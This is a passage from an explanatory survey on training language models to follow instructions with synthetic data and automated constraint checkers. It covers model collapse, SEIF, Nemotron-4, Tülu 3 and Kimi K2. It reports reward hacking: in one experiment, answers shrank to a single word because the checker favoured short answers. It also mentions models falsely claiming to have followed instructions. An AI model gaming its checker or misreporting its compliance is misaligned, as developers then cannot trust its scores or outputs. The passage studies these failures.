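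Training on constraints rarely matches the conditions under which Shumailov and colleagues studied model collapse. Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 only once, and human-written examples guided every batch of new instructions. SEIF reuses the same 5,120 instructions in every round, rewards answers for the constraints they meet, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Its IFEval scores held steady in the extra rounds, so they showed no sign of collapse.

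The conditions in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof don't hold either, because these methods don't mix the model's original training text with the new data. A stable IFEval score also doesn't show that answers remain varied, since a model could write nearly the same letter to every customer and still meet the word limit each time. To test for this, researchers could sample many answers to the same requests after each round and measure how much they differ.

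A different kind of collapse has already occurred in training with checkers. In Goldstein and colleagues' IFTrain experiment, answers shrank to as little as one word. This happened because the checker scored very short answers highly, not because bad data slipped past it. Training moved the model towards what the checker rewarded, much as Yi and colleagues' analysis would predict.

### What developers use

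Song and colleagues call combining human and generated data standard practice, and cite Nemotron-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2 as recent models trained partly on their own outputs. According to NVIDIA's technical report (2024), over 98% of the alignment training data for Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, but NVIDIA used half of these to train the reward model, which then helped select the synthetic data. A small amount of human data can therefore influence a very large dataset.

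Tülu 3, also from 2024, relied more on a stronger model. GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's training prompts with constraints and judged which answers were better for DPO. During reinforcement learning, programs checked whether answers met the constraints.

Moonshot AI combined most of the approaches in the table at the start of this section to train Kimi K2, according to its 2025 report. Programs check constraints such as length, a judge model checks those that need interpretation, and a further check looks for false claims that an instruction was followed. The requests come from the company's staff, from a procedure modelled on AutoIF, and from a model trained to write requests that expose weaknesses, similar to SEIF's Instructor.

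The 2026 *Rufus-Air* recipe still starts with constraints written by hand. SEIF has the model in training write them instead, but its Instructor works from a list of constraint types that people wrote.
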